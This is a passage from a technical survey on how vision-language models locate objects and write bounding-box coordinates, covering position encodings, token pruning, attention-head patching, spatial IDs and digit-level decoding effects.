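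To separate the two explanations, the researchers located both objects in 57% to 63% of the questions. Shuffles that reversed the objects' order changed answers 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more often than shuffles that kept it, depending on the model, so order matters. But the shuffles that kept the order still changed 16.6% to 43.5% of the answers, and these changes must come from damage or something other than order.

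The effect of shifting all columns by half the grid is harder to interpret. The shift changed 77.6% to 84.0% of the answers, nearly as many as the mirror did. In InternVL3-2B, it changed more answers when it kept the objects' order than when it reversed that order.

What'sUp, a set of photographs of household objects in controlled arrangements, allows a stricter test because its questions have four options (left, right, on and under), so a changed answer would land on the opposite side only one time in three by chance. Mirroring the encoder's columns changed nearly every left–right answer, and 72.1% to 94.9% of all left–right answers switched to the opposite side. Of the answers that random shuffles changed in the Qwen models, only 3% to 39% switched to the opposite side, mostly below the chance rate, so shuffling mostly disrupted the answers without reversing them.

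This problem affects the box result less. A damaged model could easily pick the other of two options, but it is unlikely to produce one particular box by accident, so 57.3% against 3.8% is in some ways stronger evidence than the 95.4% in multiple choice. However, the researchers decided on the box analysis after the main experiments and didn't report random shuffles for it. Another 32.8% of the 7B model's boxes fitted none of the outcomes they had defined.

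Unlike flipping the image itself, mirroring the patch positions leaves the pixels inside each patch unflipped, so neighboring patches no longer fit together. Mirroring lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on counting questions by 18.3 percentage points, whereas flipping the image did not lower it. In a test with single printed words, mirroring reduced reading accuracy to zero, although about a third of the answers began with the word's letters in reverse.

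The encoder's position code largely determines which side of the image the box lands on. The experiment shows little about how the model places the box's edges, because an IoU threshold of 0.5 accepts boxes whose edges are only roughly right.

### When pruning gives tokens the wrong positions

Evidence for the other encoding comes from work on token pruning, which drops image tokens to save computation. If the language model renumbers the remaining tokens from the start, a token from the bottom of the image may get a position id that belonged to a token in the middle before pruning.

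In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped half of the image tokens and compared renumbering the remaining tokens with keeping their original position ids. GQA, used here for comparison, consists of questions about everyday photographs and doesn't require boxes as answers.

| Model and test | All tokens | Half dropped, renumbered | Half dropped, original ids |
|---|---|---|---|
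| LLaVA-1.5-7B, RefCOCO | 56.1% | 15.3% | 51.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA | 61.9% | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2, RefCOCO | 88.7% | 2.7% | 68.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2, GQA | 59.6% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Shikra, RefCOCO | 87.7% | 9.4% | 49.3% |

In MiniGPT-v2, dropping 1% of the tokens cut RefCOCO accuracy from 87.4% to 18.6%, which the lost content can't explain. The pruning method sorts the remaining tokens by importance before the language model numbers them, so nearly every token can end up with the wrong position id. Chien and colleagues confirmed the effect of wrong ids in LLaVA by shuffling or shifting them without removing any tokens, which badly hurt grounding but hardly changed GQA performance.

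They suspect that LLaVA's encoder loses position information as patches pass through its layers. A linear probe identified a patch's exact cell 98.4% of the time after the encoder's first layer, but only 2.6% of the time at the layer that feeds the language model. A guess one cell off counted as wrong, and 2.6% is still about fifteen times chance with 576 cells, so some position information remains.

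Grounding evidently depends on which tokens are kept, as well as on correct position ids. In Shikra, restoring the original ids brought accuracy back to 49.3% when the method kept the tokens it rated most important, but to 79.0% when it kept a random half.

*Nüwa* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) reports the same effect in LLaVA-1.5 with 128 of the 576 tokens left. VisionZip, a pruning method that compresses the remaining position ids into a small range, scored 4.5% on RefCOCO. Stretching the ids back over the full range raised this to 21.4%, while its GQA score rose by only 0.9 points. The same change raised the RefCOCO score of FastV, which already keeps the original ids, from 10.3% to 13.4%. The unpruned model scores 58.3%, so most of FastV's loss comes from something other than wrong ids.

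In *FocusUI*, Ouyang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned to click on controls in screenshots. Dropping half of the tokens lowered its ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy from 40.9% to 29.2%, which they attribute to jumps in the height and width ids. When they put one trained marker at the end of each run of dropped tokens, accuracy was 42.3%.

That explanation is doubtful. The ids jump because the surviving tokens keep their own ids, so the rotation angles between any two of them don't change. In the width pairs, even a jump across the whole screen would change the angles only slightly. The markers may help because they show the model where something is missing, or because they give it extra tokens to compute with. The study doesn't test wrong ids, and it has no question-answering scores for comparison.

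### A signal spread over the whole image

Pruning could also destroy position information that the encoder stores in the background. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found such information when they showed five models three colored squares in a row or column and asked for the color of the square on one side of the middle one.

Researchers tested Qwen2-VL-7B on images with a colored square on each side. They exchanged the image tokens on the left with those on the right, using vectors from a second image so that the colors stayed in place. Exchanging only the tokens that cover the squares didn't reliably change the answer. Exchanging whole strips, including the empty background above and below the squares, made the model name the square on the opposite side. The strip exchange had this effect when applied to the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model, before the language model had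 processed them.

They then erased the layout from those vectors by replacing each square's vectors with those of a square of the same color alone in the middle of an image, and the background's vectors with those of an empty image. Accuracy on the colored squares fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. The remaining accuracy comes from a second mechanism, in which the language model works out the order of the squares itself in its middle layers.

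This backup contains almost only relative order, which is enough to tell which square comes first but not to determine a coordinate. The encoder's signal also contains absolute position.

Pixtral-12B was an exception. Its encoder supplied little usable information about layout, and the language model seemed to construct the order itself. Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about colored squares correctly, while the other four models were at or near 100%.

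In photographs, the researchers strengthened the signal by adding the direction found by a probe to every image token. This corrected 32% to 38% of the left–right and above–below questions that Qwen2-VL-2B had got wrong and that the researchers hadn't used to choose the strength. Adding random directions corrected 16% to 19%. The groups are small, with 31 and 21 questions.

If the encoder spreads layout information across background tokens, dropping those tokens removes some of that information, even when the object's tokens are kept with the correct position ids. This could explain some of the losses in the Qwen2.5-VL experiments. It seems less likely for LLaVA-1.5, where Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced a limited number of random image tokens without harming localization.

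### Do the results conflict?

The studies differ in their models, their edits and the answers they asked for.

| Study | Models | Form of the answer | Position information that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | pixel coordinates | encoder's code; language-model test weak |
| Cui, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 | option letter | encoder's code |
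| Chien and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Shikra | decimals between 0 and 1 | language-model ids |
| Chien and colleagues | MiniGPT-v2 | whole numbers from 0 to 100 | language-model ids |
| Huang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | decimals between 0 and 1 | language-model ids, and the tokens themselves |
| Ouyang and colleagues | fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | special token that selects a patch | markers for dropped tokens |
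| Cui, Prakash and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3, Pixtral | one word | encoder's signal, except in Pixtral |

Part of the disagreement is explained by differences between the tasks. A model can answer a left–right question from the order of two objects, but a bounding box needs four numbers. Cui, Yang and colleagues suggest that the language model's position ids may help it select or locate the right tokens without determining which side they are on. If so, wrong ids could make a box inaccurate without changing the answer to a left–right question.

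The task is probably only part of the explanation. The same paper cites earlier work in which shuffling LLaVA-1.5's image tokens barely changed its CV-Bench accuracy but sharply lowered its accuracy on a synthetic spatial test without shortcuts. So LLaVA-1.5 seems to need the language model's positions for spatial questions too. Qwen3-VL-4B showed no such need on What'sUp's controlled photographs, where mirroring its width ids changed only 1.5% of its left–right answers.

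The encoder is the most likely reason for this difference. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, which stays frozen while the language model learns to write boxes. Caption matching does not reward the encoder for passing on exact positions. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, the encoder was trained together with the language model, so it could learn to pass on exact positions. This is an inference from comparing whole models, which also differ in size, data and age.

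The edits also differ in strength, because mirroring within rows keeps neighboring tokens adjacent, while sorting by importance mixes tokens from across the image. Worse answers after scrambling the ids don't prove that a model reads coordinates from them. Random shuffles in the encoder also broke answers, but without moving them to the opposite side. The nearly unchanged GQA scores do suggest that the damage wasn't general, since the models could still recognize what was in the picture.

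Output format doesn't explain which position encoding matters either. Wrong position ids ruined boxes whether the coordinates were decimals or whole numbers, and the model that selects a patch without writing coordinates also lost accuracy under pruning. But the three older models all use normalized coordinates, so comparing them with Qwen2.5-VL can't isolate the effect of the coordinate frame.

Two experiments would help show which encoding the answer depends on. The first is to mirror the position ids in LLaVA-1.5's language model and check whether its boxes move to the mirrored location or only become less accurate. The second is to do the same in Qwen3-VL or InternVL3 while they write boxes, because in those models the edit changes the rotation angles enough to be a meaningful test.

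## How the language model finds the object and its edges

A position code marks where each image token lies. To draw a box, the model must also work out which tokens show the object and where the object ends. Schaumlöffel and colleagues give the most detailed account of this step, for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and InternVL-3.5 with 8 billion. They argue that the language model puts a box around the area marked out by the object's image tokens, however the tokens inside it are arranged. Their evidence is good for LLaVA but much weaker for InternVL.

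### Removing the object

The experiments use COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. The researchers kept only photographs with a single object of the requested kind. A model can sometimes guess where an object is from its surroundings, so they made copies with the object painted out. They kept an object only if all three models identified it in the original but not in the copy, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images.

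They then replaced chosen image tokens with an average vector and asked the model for the object's bounding box. The score is the share of correct boxes, averaged over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Image tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| The object except its outermost tokens | 31.7% | 43.7% | 72.4% |
| The whole object | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
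| The object and one ring of tokens around it | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| Random tokens, 8% of the image | 35.1% | 45.3% | 71.7% |

The second row is the most informative about edges. InternVL places its boxes almost as well when the middle of the object is removed, so the outermost tokens seem to be enough. The comparison somewhat understates how much the middle matters, because an object only two tokens wide has no middle to remove.

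Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this design in *Grounding Isn't Knowing* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which normally writes pixel coordinates. On 614 photographs from What'sUp, the model scored 84.5% for the first object in each question. It scored 84.6% without the tokens for the object's middle and 19.6% without the tokens for the whole object. The outermost tokens therefore seem to matter most in a model that writes pixel coordinates too.

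Schaumlöffel and colleagues also removed the object from only some of InternVL's views of the image. Removing it from only the tiles lowered the score from 72.6% to 62.9%, while removing it from only the small copy of the whole image lowered the score to 36.2%. Removing large objects from the tiles even helped slightly. One likely reason the tiles matter less is that each shows only part of the image, so the model would have to add the tile's offset to turn a position in the tile into a coordinate.

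### Enlarging and shuffling the object

Removing an object's tokens shows that a model relies on them, but not what information it uses from them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore enlarged objects by copying randomly chosen tokens from inside the object into one or two rings of tokens around it, so that a face might gain an eye below its mouth. In all three models, the predicted boxes grew too. With one added ring, they best matched the true box enlarged by one token, and with two rings, the true box enlarged by two.

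In the next test, they shuffled the tokens.

| Tokens shuffled | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Only within the object | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| The whole image | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The researchers call the mechanism containerization, meaning that the object's tokens jointly form a container and their order inside it is largely irrelevant. Their description of the loss from shuffling within the object as slight fits LLaVA but not InternVL, which lost 34.9 percentage points, nearly half its score. InternVL still named the objects as well as before (83.2% against 83.3%), so the shuffled tokens remained recognizable.

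InternVL may have more precision to lose. A token at the object's edge shows part of the object and part of the background, and the model can use this to locate the edge within that token. Shuffling moves such tokens into the middle of the object. The average object covers roughly 6 × 6 tokens in InternVL's small copy, so an inward error of half a token at every edge lowers the IoU to about 0.7. A model whose boxes all passed the 0.5 threshold and failed the other two would score 33.3%, close to InternVL's 37.7%. The averaged score can't show whether the boxes were only imprecise or whether many missed their objects completely.

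The encoder's position code could also contribute. InternVL's tokens may keep their original position information when they move. The object would still contain the same set of positions, so its outline shouldn't change, but the mismatch between a token's original position and its new place in the sequence could disrupt the model's processing. LLaVA's encoder passes on little exact position information, so the mismatch would be weaker there.

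InternVL can't depend on the encoder's positions alone, though, because its boxes grew even when the tokens copied into the rings came from inside the object. A token's place in the sequence must also have some effect. So the containerization claim holds fairly well for the rough extent of an object in all three models, but for precise edges in InternVL, the arrangement inside the object matters a great deal.

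### The layers where position is readable

Linear probes could predict a patch's row and column from the early layers of both vision encoders, but mostly not from the last ones. In the language model, probe accuracy started low and rose again, peaking around layers 12 and 13 in the two LLaVA models and at layer 7 in InternVL. Liu and colleagues found a peak around layer 10 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the language model reconstructs the layout of the image instead of relying on positions from the encoder. After the projector, probes could still identify the four corners well. Inside the language model, the probes were more accurate near the ends of rows, and the researchers suggest that the model uses these positions as anchors, much like line breaks in a text.

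The evidence for anchors is thin because it comes from probe accuracy, not from an experiment that removes the corners. In LLaVA, the image always fills the same 576 positions in the sequence, so an image token's position already determines its row and column, and the model wouldn't need to find line breaks.

The wider conclusion is also hard to accept for InternVL. When Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the encoder's position code in InternVL3, an earlier version, about nine in ten left–right answers changed. A probe that must predict the exact row or column can miss a coarser signal that the language model can use.

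### The layers and heads that produce the box

In InternVL, blocking attention to the object hurt the boxes most in the middle and later layers, deeper than in LLaVA. To narrow this down, Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested single attention heads. A head is one of the many attention operations that each layer runs in parallel, and each has its own way of selecting which tokens to take information from.

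They took 50 photographs and ran each model on the original and on the copy with the object painted out. Then they copied the output of one head, at the tokens of the request, from the first run into the second. To measure the effect, they supplied the correct box token by token and calculated the perplexity, which is low when the model gives each correct token a high probability. They left out brackets and other fixed characters, which the model predicts almost perfectly anyway. The head's mediation fraction is

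MF = (P_removed − P_patched) / (P_removed − P_original)

where each P is the perplexity in one of the runs. Suppose the perplexity is 2 with the object present, 12 with the object painted out and 7 after patching. The head has then closed half of the gap, and its mediation fraction is 0.5.

Nearly all heads scored close to zero. The important ones were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL's. The two ranges are slightly closer when measured as a share of total depth, because LLaVA's language model has 32 layers and InternVL's has 36. The ranges are then about 34% to 50% of the way through for LLaVA and 44% to 61% for InternVL.

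The heads for boxes also differ from the heads for naming objects. Of the ten most important heads for each task, two are the same in LLaVA and one in InternVL. When the researchers switched off heads in order of importance for boxes, localization dropped much faster than when they switched off the same number of unimportant heads. Switching off the heads for naming also hurt localization. The researchers take this as evidence that the model works in two steps, first identifying the object and then working out its extent. This is plausible, but switching off the naming heads could also hurt localization because those heads matter for many tasks.

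This patching experiment links particular attention heads to the coordinates the model writes, because it measures the probability of the correct digits. But painting out an object removes information about both what it is and where it is, so a successful patch may restore either or both. Patching between two images with the same object in different places would isolate location and show whether the written coordinates change to match the new position.

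### Heads that look at the right place

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found heads for localization without asking the model for coordinates. For every head, they looked at how the last token of the request attends to the image. A head qualified if enough of its attention fell on the image (at least 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B) and was concentrated in one place.

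To measure concentration, they marked every cell of the grid with above-average attention and grouped touching cells into patches of area. If a share pᵢ of the marked cells lies in group i, the spatial entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A single group has an entropy of 0. Two groups of 30 and 10 cells have an entropy of 0.56 with natural logarithms. For each of 1,000 phrases from RefCOCO, the researchers listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy and counted how often each head made the list. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, heads 24 and 13 of layer 14 made the list most often. The researchers call heads of this kind localization heads.

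The counting matters because a head can focus sharply on the wrong thing. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 67.4% on RefCOCO using each image's most concentrated heads, and 87.2% using the same three heads for every image.

To get a box, they smoothed and added the attention maps of three heads, kept the strongest area and drew a rectangle around it. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this scored 86.5% on the RefCOCO validation set, almost as high as the 87.0% of Shikra-7B, a model trained to write boxes. When Chien and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B write the boxes itself, it scored only 56.1% on RefCOCO. The two studies may differ in details, but a gap of 30 points suggests that the model often attends to the right place and then loses accuracy when it writes the coordinates.

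Layer 14 is within the range that Schaumlöffel and colleagues found by patching. The two methods may have picked out some of the same heads, but an attention map shows only where a head takes information from, not whether the written answer depends on it.

### Which coordinate format did the models use?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues gave every model the same request, "Please provide the bounding box coordinates of the", followed by the name of the object. The request names no coordinate format, so each model had to use the one it had learned in training. LLaVA-1.5 writes decimals between 0 and 1. According to InternVL's *Chat Data Format*, the developers scale each coordinate to a range of 0 to 1000, round it to a whole number and put the box between markers. In their own grounding tests, they also put markers around the description in the prompt. The study's request has no markers, which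 may have reduced InternVL's accuracy.

Both formats are normalized, so this comparison can't show anything about pixels. They also write numbers similarly, with the left edge of the example box at 268 on InternVL's scale and 0.268 to three decimals. But the models differ in nearly every other way.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | decimals between 0 and 1 | whole numbers from 0 to 1000 |
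| Vision encoder | CLIP | InternViT |
| Image layout | one padded square | small copy and up to six tiles |
| Image tokens | 576 | 256 for each view, up to 1,792 |
| Language model | Vicuna, 7 or 13 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
| Layers of the important heads | 11–16 | 16–22 |

Any of these could change which layers contain the important heads. For example, InternVL has to combine several views of the object, which might take additional layers. It is also much better at the task, and producing precise boxes may require steps that LLaVA doesn't perform. Comparing only one model of each kind can't separate the effects of the format, the encoder, the tiling and the language model on the depth of these heads.

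Results from Qwen2.5-VL-7B weakly suggest that the format isn't the main cause. Liu and colleagues found that blocking attention to the object hurt the model's boxes most in layers 16 to 23. As with InternVL, the effect peaked later than in LLaVA-1.5-7B, even though Qwen uses pixel coordinates and InternVL uses a normalized scale. But Qwen differs from both of the other models in just as many ways, and its important attention heads were more scattered.

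### Spatial IDs at the object's name

The location also has to get from the image tokens to the text. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, propose that it passes through the object's name in the question. When the model processes the word "dog", its middle layers add a "spatial ID" to that word's vector, a component that depends on where the dog is.

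They first asked models the same left–right question about a photograph and its mirror image, and copied activations from the mirrored run into the original run. Copying the activations at the image tokens changed the answer only in earlier layers, while copying those at all the text tokens changed it in later layers. Copying only those at the object names changed the answer in a narrow band of layers in between, as expected if the location passes through those words.

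To extract the IDs, the researchers placed images of 55 objects in the cells of a 4 × 4 grid, on random backgrounds, and asked whether the object was there. Let φₒ(i, j) be the vector of the object's name, at a chosen layer, when object o is in cell (i, j). Then

Δₒ(i, j) = φₒ(i, j) − mean of φₒ over all 16 cells

Δ(i, j) = mean of Δₒ(i, j) over all objects

The first step removes the part of the word "dog"'s contribution that is the same wherever the dog is. The second averages out anything specific to dogs. The result is the cell's spatial ID.

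The researchers also calculated a horizontal direction by averaging the difference between the IDs of cells farther right and cells farther left, and a vertical direction in the same way. Plotted along these two directions, the 16 IDs form an approximate grid that matches the layout of the cells in the image. The signal is roughly linear, in that moving an object one cell to the right adds about the same vector wherever the object starts. In some models, however, the two directions are strongly correlated, so the IDs partly mix horizontal and vertical position.

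For the steering test on real photographs, the researchers changed the vector of the object's name by adding the ID of one side of the image and subtracting the ID of the mirrored cell. Across 11 models, this reversed the preference between the right answer and its opposite in a median of 64–65% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5% of cases. That rate is high for random vectors, probably because the researchers scaled the vectors to five times the length of the activation they were changing. The difference between the two rates is still large enough to show that the vector's direction matters.

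Steering of this kind tests a mechanism but doesn't make a model better at finding objects. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) points out that such steering puts label information into the model, because someone has to supply the location first.

In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) traced the same signal back to the image tokens. They extracted what they call location IDs from the object's image tokens and from its name in the question. When they replaced the image tokens with those from a scene where two objects had swapped places, the location IDs at the names shifted and many answers reversed. Changing the IDs at the names directly reversed up to 75.0% of answers in LLaVA-1.6, 93.8% in InternVL-3.5-8B and 87.5% in Pixtral-12B, each at its most sensitive layer.

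They also described the scenes in words instead of showing them. The same kind of steering, at the most sensitive layer, still reversed 46% to 65% of answers in the plain language models from which the three vision-language models were built, even though these models had never processed an image. Location IDs may therefore be partly a general way of tracking an arrangement, which a vision-language model gets from its language model. The labels in these experiments were also coarse, with at most three positions along each axis.

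### From "left" and "right" to coordinates

Neither study links these IDs to written coordinates. Kang, Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities of words such as "left", "right", "above", "near" and "yes", while Song and colleagues measured answers about left, right, above and below.

A simple test of the connection would be to ask for a box, shift the ID at the object's name one cell to the right on the 4 × 4 grid, and read the new coordinates. If the box depends on the ID, the coordinates of its left and right edges should both increase by about 250 on the 0–1000 scale. The images used to derive the IDs were all 896 × 896 pixels, so the increase should be 224 if the model answers in pixels. Because the image size never varied, we can't tell from the existing IDs whether they represent pixels or fractions of the image.

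The IDs may not be enough to produce a box, because they distinguish only 16 cells and a good box needs edges accurate to a few pixels. Each ID is also averaged over objects of four sizes at the same location, so it encodes an object's position but not its width or height. An ID might set the rough position while the edges come from the image tokens through other heads.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the model uses partly different mechanisms to produce boxes and relation words. When they removed the first object's tokens from the input of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model's box score fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on the relation between the two objects fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Only two heads were among the ten most important for both tasks.

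The small drop in relation accuracy is less surprising given that the researchers removed only one object at a time. In a photograph of two objects side by side, a model can often infer the relation from the position of the remaining object. The background tokens may also have kept some of the layout. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B don't show whether removing an object affects relation accuracy, because the model answered only 24.8% of the four-option questions correctly before any object was removed, which is no better than guessing.

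A model can correctly answer "left" without being able to place a box, so a result for one kind of answer may not apply to the other. InternVL-3.5-8B would be a good model for the missing test because both the box and location-ID experiments have already used it.

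## How a position becomes a string of digits

Once a model has located the left edge of the example box, it outputs the position in pixels as 3, 0, 0 and then a comma, one step at a time. At each step, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable token.

### What each digit is worth

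If the model writes 400 instead of 300, the left edge moves by 100 pixels, and the IoU of an otherwise perfect box falls to 0.64. With 310 the IoU is 0.96, and with 301 it is above 0.99. The other formats work the same way. In the example image, an error of one in the hundreds digit on the 0–1000 scale, or in Shikra's first decimal place, moves the edge by 112 pixels.

A wrong first digit limits how close the rest of the number can come to the correct position, and the limit depends on how near the correct number is to a change of first digit. For an edge at x = 300 pixels, a model that starts with 2 instead of 3 can still write 299, which is one pixel off. On the 0–1000 scale the same edge is 268, and if the model starts with 3 instead of 2, the closest number it can write is 300, about 36 pixels too far right. An edge at x = 336 pixels is 300 on the 0–1000 scale, so for that edge a model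 can come closer after a wrong first digit if it writes 0–1000 coordinates than if it writes pixels.

Whether models use this second chance has to be tested. In ordinary training, the digits before the one being predicted are always correct, so a model never practices recovering from its own mistakes. If it treats the digits as one number, it should follow a mistaken 2 with 99, giving 299. If it works out each digit separately, it might follow the 2 with 00, giving 200. *Next Token Is Enough* (2025) raises the similar question of whether models that rate image quality memorize the digits at each position or understand the number as a whole.

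Models are usually surest of the first digit. In *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that in Qwen2.5-VL the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up is typically widest at the first digit and narrows over later digits. That makes sense, because a rough position is often enough to determine the first digit. Mistakes there should be rarer than mistakes in the last digit, but in a three-digit coordinate each one can produce an error a hundred times as large.

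### A leading 1

Without leading zeros, a coordinate that starts with the digit 1 could be 1, 17, 170 or 1700. The probability a model assigns to 1 as the first token is therefore the sum of its probabilities for all coordinates that start with 1, which may be far apart in the image.

| Format | Values that begin with 1 | Share of all values |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, image 1120 wide | 1, 10–19, 100–199, 1000–1119 | 21% |
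| Pixels, image 2240 wide | 1, 10–19, 100–199, 1000–1999 | 50% |
| 0–1000 scale | 1, 10–19, 100–199, 1000 | 11% |
| Shikra, first digit after "0." | 0.100–0.199 | 10% |

The first decimal digit of Shikra's horizontal coordinate rises steadily from left to right. The first digit of a pixel coordinate runs from 0 to 9 over the first ten columns, then from 1 to 9 over the next ninety, and so on. Coordinates on the 0–1000 scale have the same irregularity, but almost all of it falls in the first tenth of the image.

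After writing 170, a model that answers in pixels must write either a comma or another digit, and the wrong one changes the value about tenfold. Shikra always writes the same number of decimals, so the comma's place is fixed.

Padding with zeros would also keep each digit's place value constant. *PanoGrounder* (2025), a system for finding objects in 3D scenes, follows the earlier model CogVLM in writing every coordinate with three digits, from 000 to 999, so an edge at 25 becomes 025. Microsoft's Phi-Ground models, which click on controls in screenshots, use the 0–1000 scale. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: the range is fixed and densely filled, which should make it easier to learn, and the "0." of a decimal carries no information.

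The reasoning above is based only on how the numbers are written. It shows that the first digit is a more complicated function of position in some formats, but not that models make more mistakes in those formats.

The nearest test comes from arithmetic, where *NumeroLogic* (Schwartz, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) put the number of digits in front of each number, so that 42 becomes 2:42. A small language model trained this way correctly answered nearly 100% of addition problems with numbers of up to three digits, compared with 88.4% for plain numbers. But most of the gain came from marking the numbers that the model reads, which alone raised accuracy to 98.1%. Marking only the answers that it writes gave 89.3%.

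A model writing a coordinate can hold the whole value in its activations before it outputs the first digit, whereas a model reading a number cannot determine the place value of a leading 1 until it reads the remaining digits. The ambiguity may therefore do less harm in grounding than the table suggests. Fine-tuning two models on the same images, one with coordinates written as 300 and the other as 0300, and counting the answers that are wrong by a factor of ten would test this.

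### Scrambling the position codes

What does a model write when it has lost track of position? Tao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the screenshots of ScreenSpot-Pro and randomly shuffled the position codes of the image patches. They repeated this with several shuffles and measured how far apart the answers ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ and ŷ⁽ʲ⁾ from two shuffles of the same input were, as a share of the diagonal of an image W pixels wide and H pixels high:

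d = ‖ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŷ⁽ʲ⁾‖ / √(W² + H²)

The mean distance was about 0.16 for both models, compared with 0.52 for two random points in a unit square. The researchers conclude that the models collapse toward a few favored coordinates rather than guessing at random.

The baseline of 0.52 is too high because it wasn't divided by the image diagonal, as the distances between answers were. Dividing it by the unit square's diagonal of 1.41 gives 0.37, and the equivalent for a widescreen image is 0.36. The shuffled answers are still less than half as far apart as random points would be, so they do cluster, but less strongly than the comparison with 0.52 implies.

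The unshuffled condition is harder to interpret. Its mean distances are 0.40 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger one, and the study describes them as distances within one input. But the models used greedy decoding, so repeated runs on the same input should give identical answers and a distance of zero. The figures are most likely distances between answers to different instructions. If so, they should be large, because the buttons are in different places, and the difference between 0.40 and 0.16 doesn't measure the effect of shuffling.

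The 3-billion-parameter model departs from the overall pattern at one image size, 1920 × 1080, the smallest in the benchmark. Its mean distance there was 0.123 without shuffling and 0.202 with it, while the larger model followed the usual pattern (0.211 and 0.128). If the unshuffled figures compare different instructions, the 0.123 could simply mean that the smaller model's answers at this size lie close together.

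Tao and colleagues also argue that high resolution weakens the position signal and produces similar clusters without shuffling, but their distances don't show a steady trend of this kind. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the mean distance without shuffling is 0.437 at 2160 × 1440, 0.504 at 3840 × 2160 and 0.335 at 6016 × 3384.

Better evidence comes from counting which numbers the models wrote, as either coordinate. The table gives the five most frequent ones, with their counts.

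| Rank | 3B, normal | 3B, shuffled | 7B, normal | 7B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1024 (397) | 1024 (591) | 1024 (296) | 1024 (902) |
| 2 | 1056 (82) | 1056 (426) | 105 (54) | 1234 (582) |
| 3 | 356 (73) | 568 (184) | 10 (35) | 567 (580) |
| 4 | 35 (44) | 1000 (182) | 2048 (26) | 672 (270) |
| 5 | 36 (39) | 238 (159) | 2058 (26) | 368 (266) |

The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 1234 and 567 almost equally often, so it probably wrote them together as "1234, 567", the digits from 1 to 7 in order. 1024 is a power of two that is common in writing about computers. The position x = 1024 is near the middle of an image 1920 pixels wide, but only about a quarter of the way across one 3840 pixels wide. A model that defaulted to a particular place, such as the center, would write different numbers for different screen sizes.

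At least some of these favored values therefore seem to come from how the model writes coordinates rather than how it processes the image. If so, they are specific to the pixel format, and a model that answers on the 0–1000 scale would favor different values. The study can't confirm this because it tested only the Qwen2.5-VL family.

### Subtracting the favorites

Tao and colleagues use the shuffled runs to correct the normal one. Their method, called Vision-PE Shuffle Guidance or VPSG, needs no training. At each step, the score of a digit v is

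score(v) = log p(v) − α · mean of log pₛ(v) over the shuffles s

where p is the probability in the normal run and pₛ the probability in a shuffled run. Commas, brackets and other tokens keep their ordinary score, log p(v).

Suppose the normal run gives 1 a probability of 0.50 as the first digit and 6 a probability of 0.35, while the shuffled runs give them 0.80 and 0.05. With α = 0.55, the value used for the first digit, 1 scores −0.57 and 6 scores 0.60. The model then writes 6, because 1 is likely even without usable positions.

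The correction's strength, α, falls by 60% with each digit, from 0.55 to 0.22, 0.09 and 0.04, and returns to 0.55 for the second coordinate. The correction therefore acts mainly on the leading digits, which affect the coordinate most. In one example, the target's center was at (659, 857). The uncorrected model gave the correct first digit a probability of 0.21 and wrote 1024 as the horizontal coordinate. The corrected model wrote both coordinates exactly.

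The average gains are small. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 11.6% to 13.3% for the smaller model and from 18.5% to 19.1% for the larger one. The larger model's gain amounts to nine or ten more correct answers out of 1,581. Tao and colleagues chose the correction's strength and its decay by trying many combinations, so tuning alone could account for a gain of that size. With three shuffles, the correction also increased the smaller model's time per answer from 3.64 to 5.27 seconds.

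Keeping α constant reduced accuracy more than using a single shuffle did. The results fell to 11.9% and 18.2%, theeventual second figure being lower than the uncorrected model's. Tao and colleagues explain that later digits are less certain, so the same correction distorts them more easily. Another reason may be that the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so subtracting it raises the score of nearly every digit, while the comma's score stays the same. At full strength, this could make the model add a digit to a number that should have ended.

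### Giving the model a ruler

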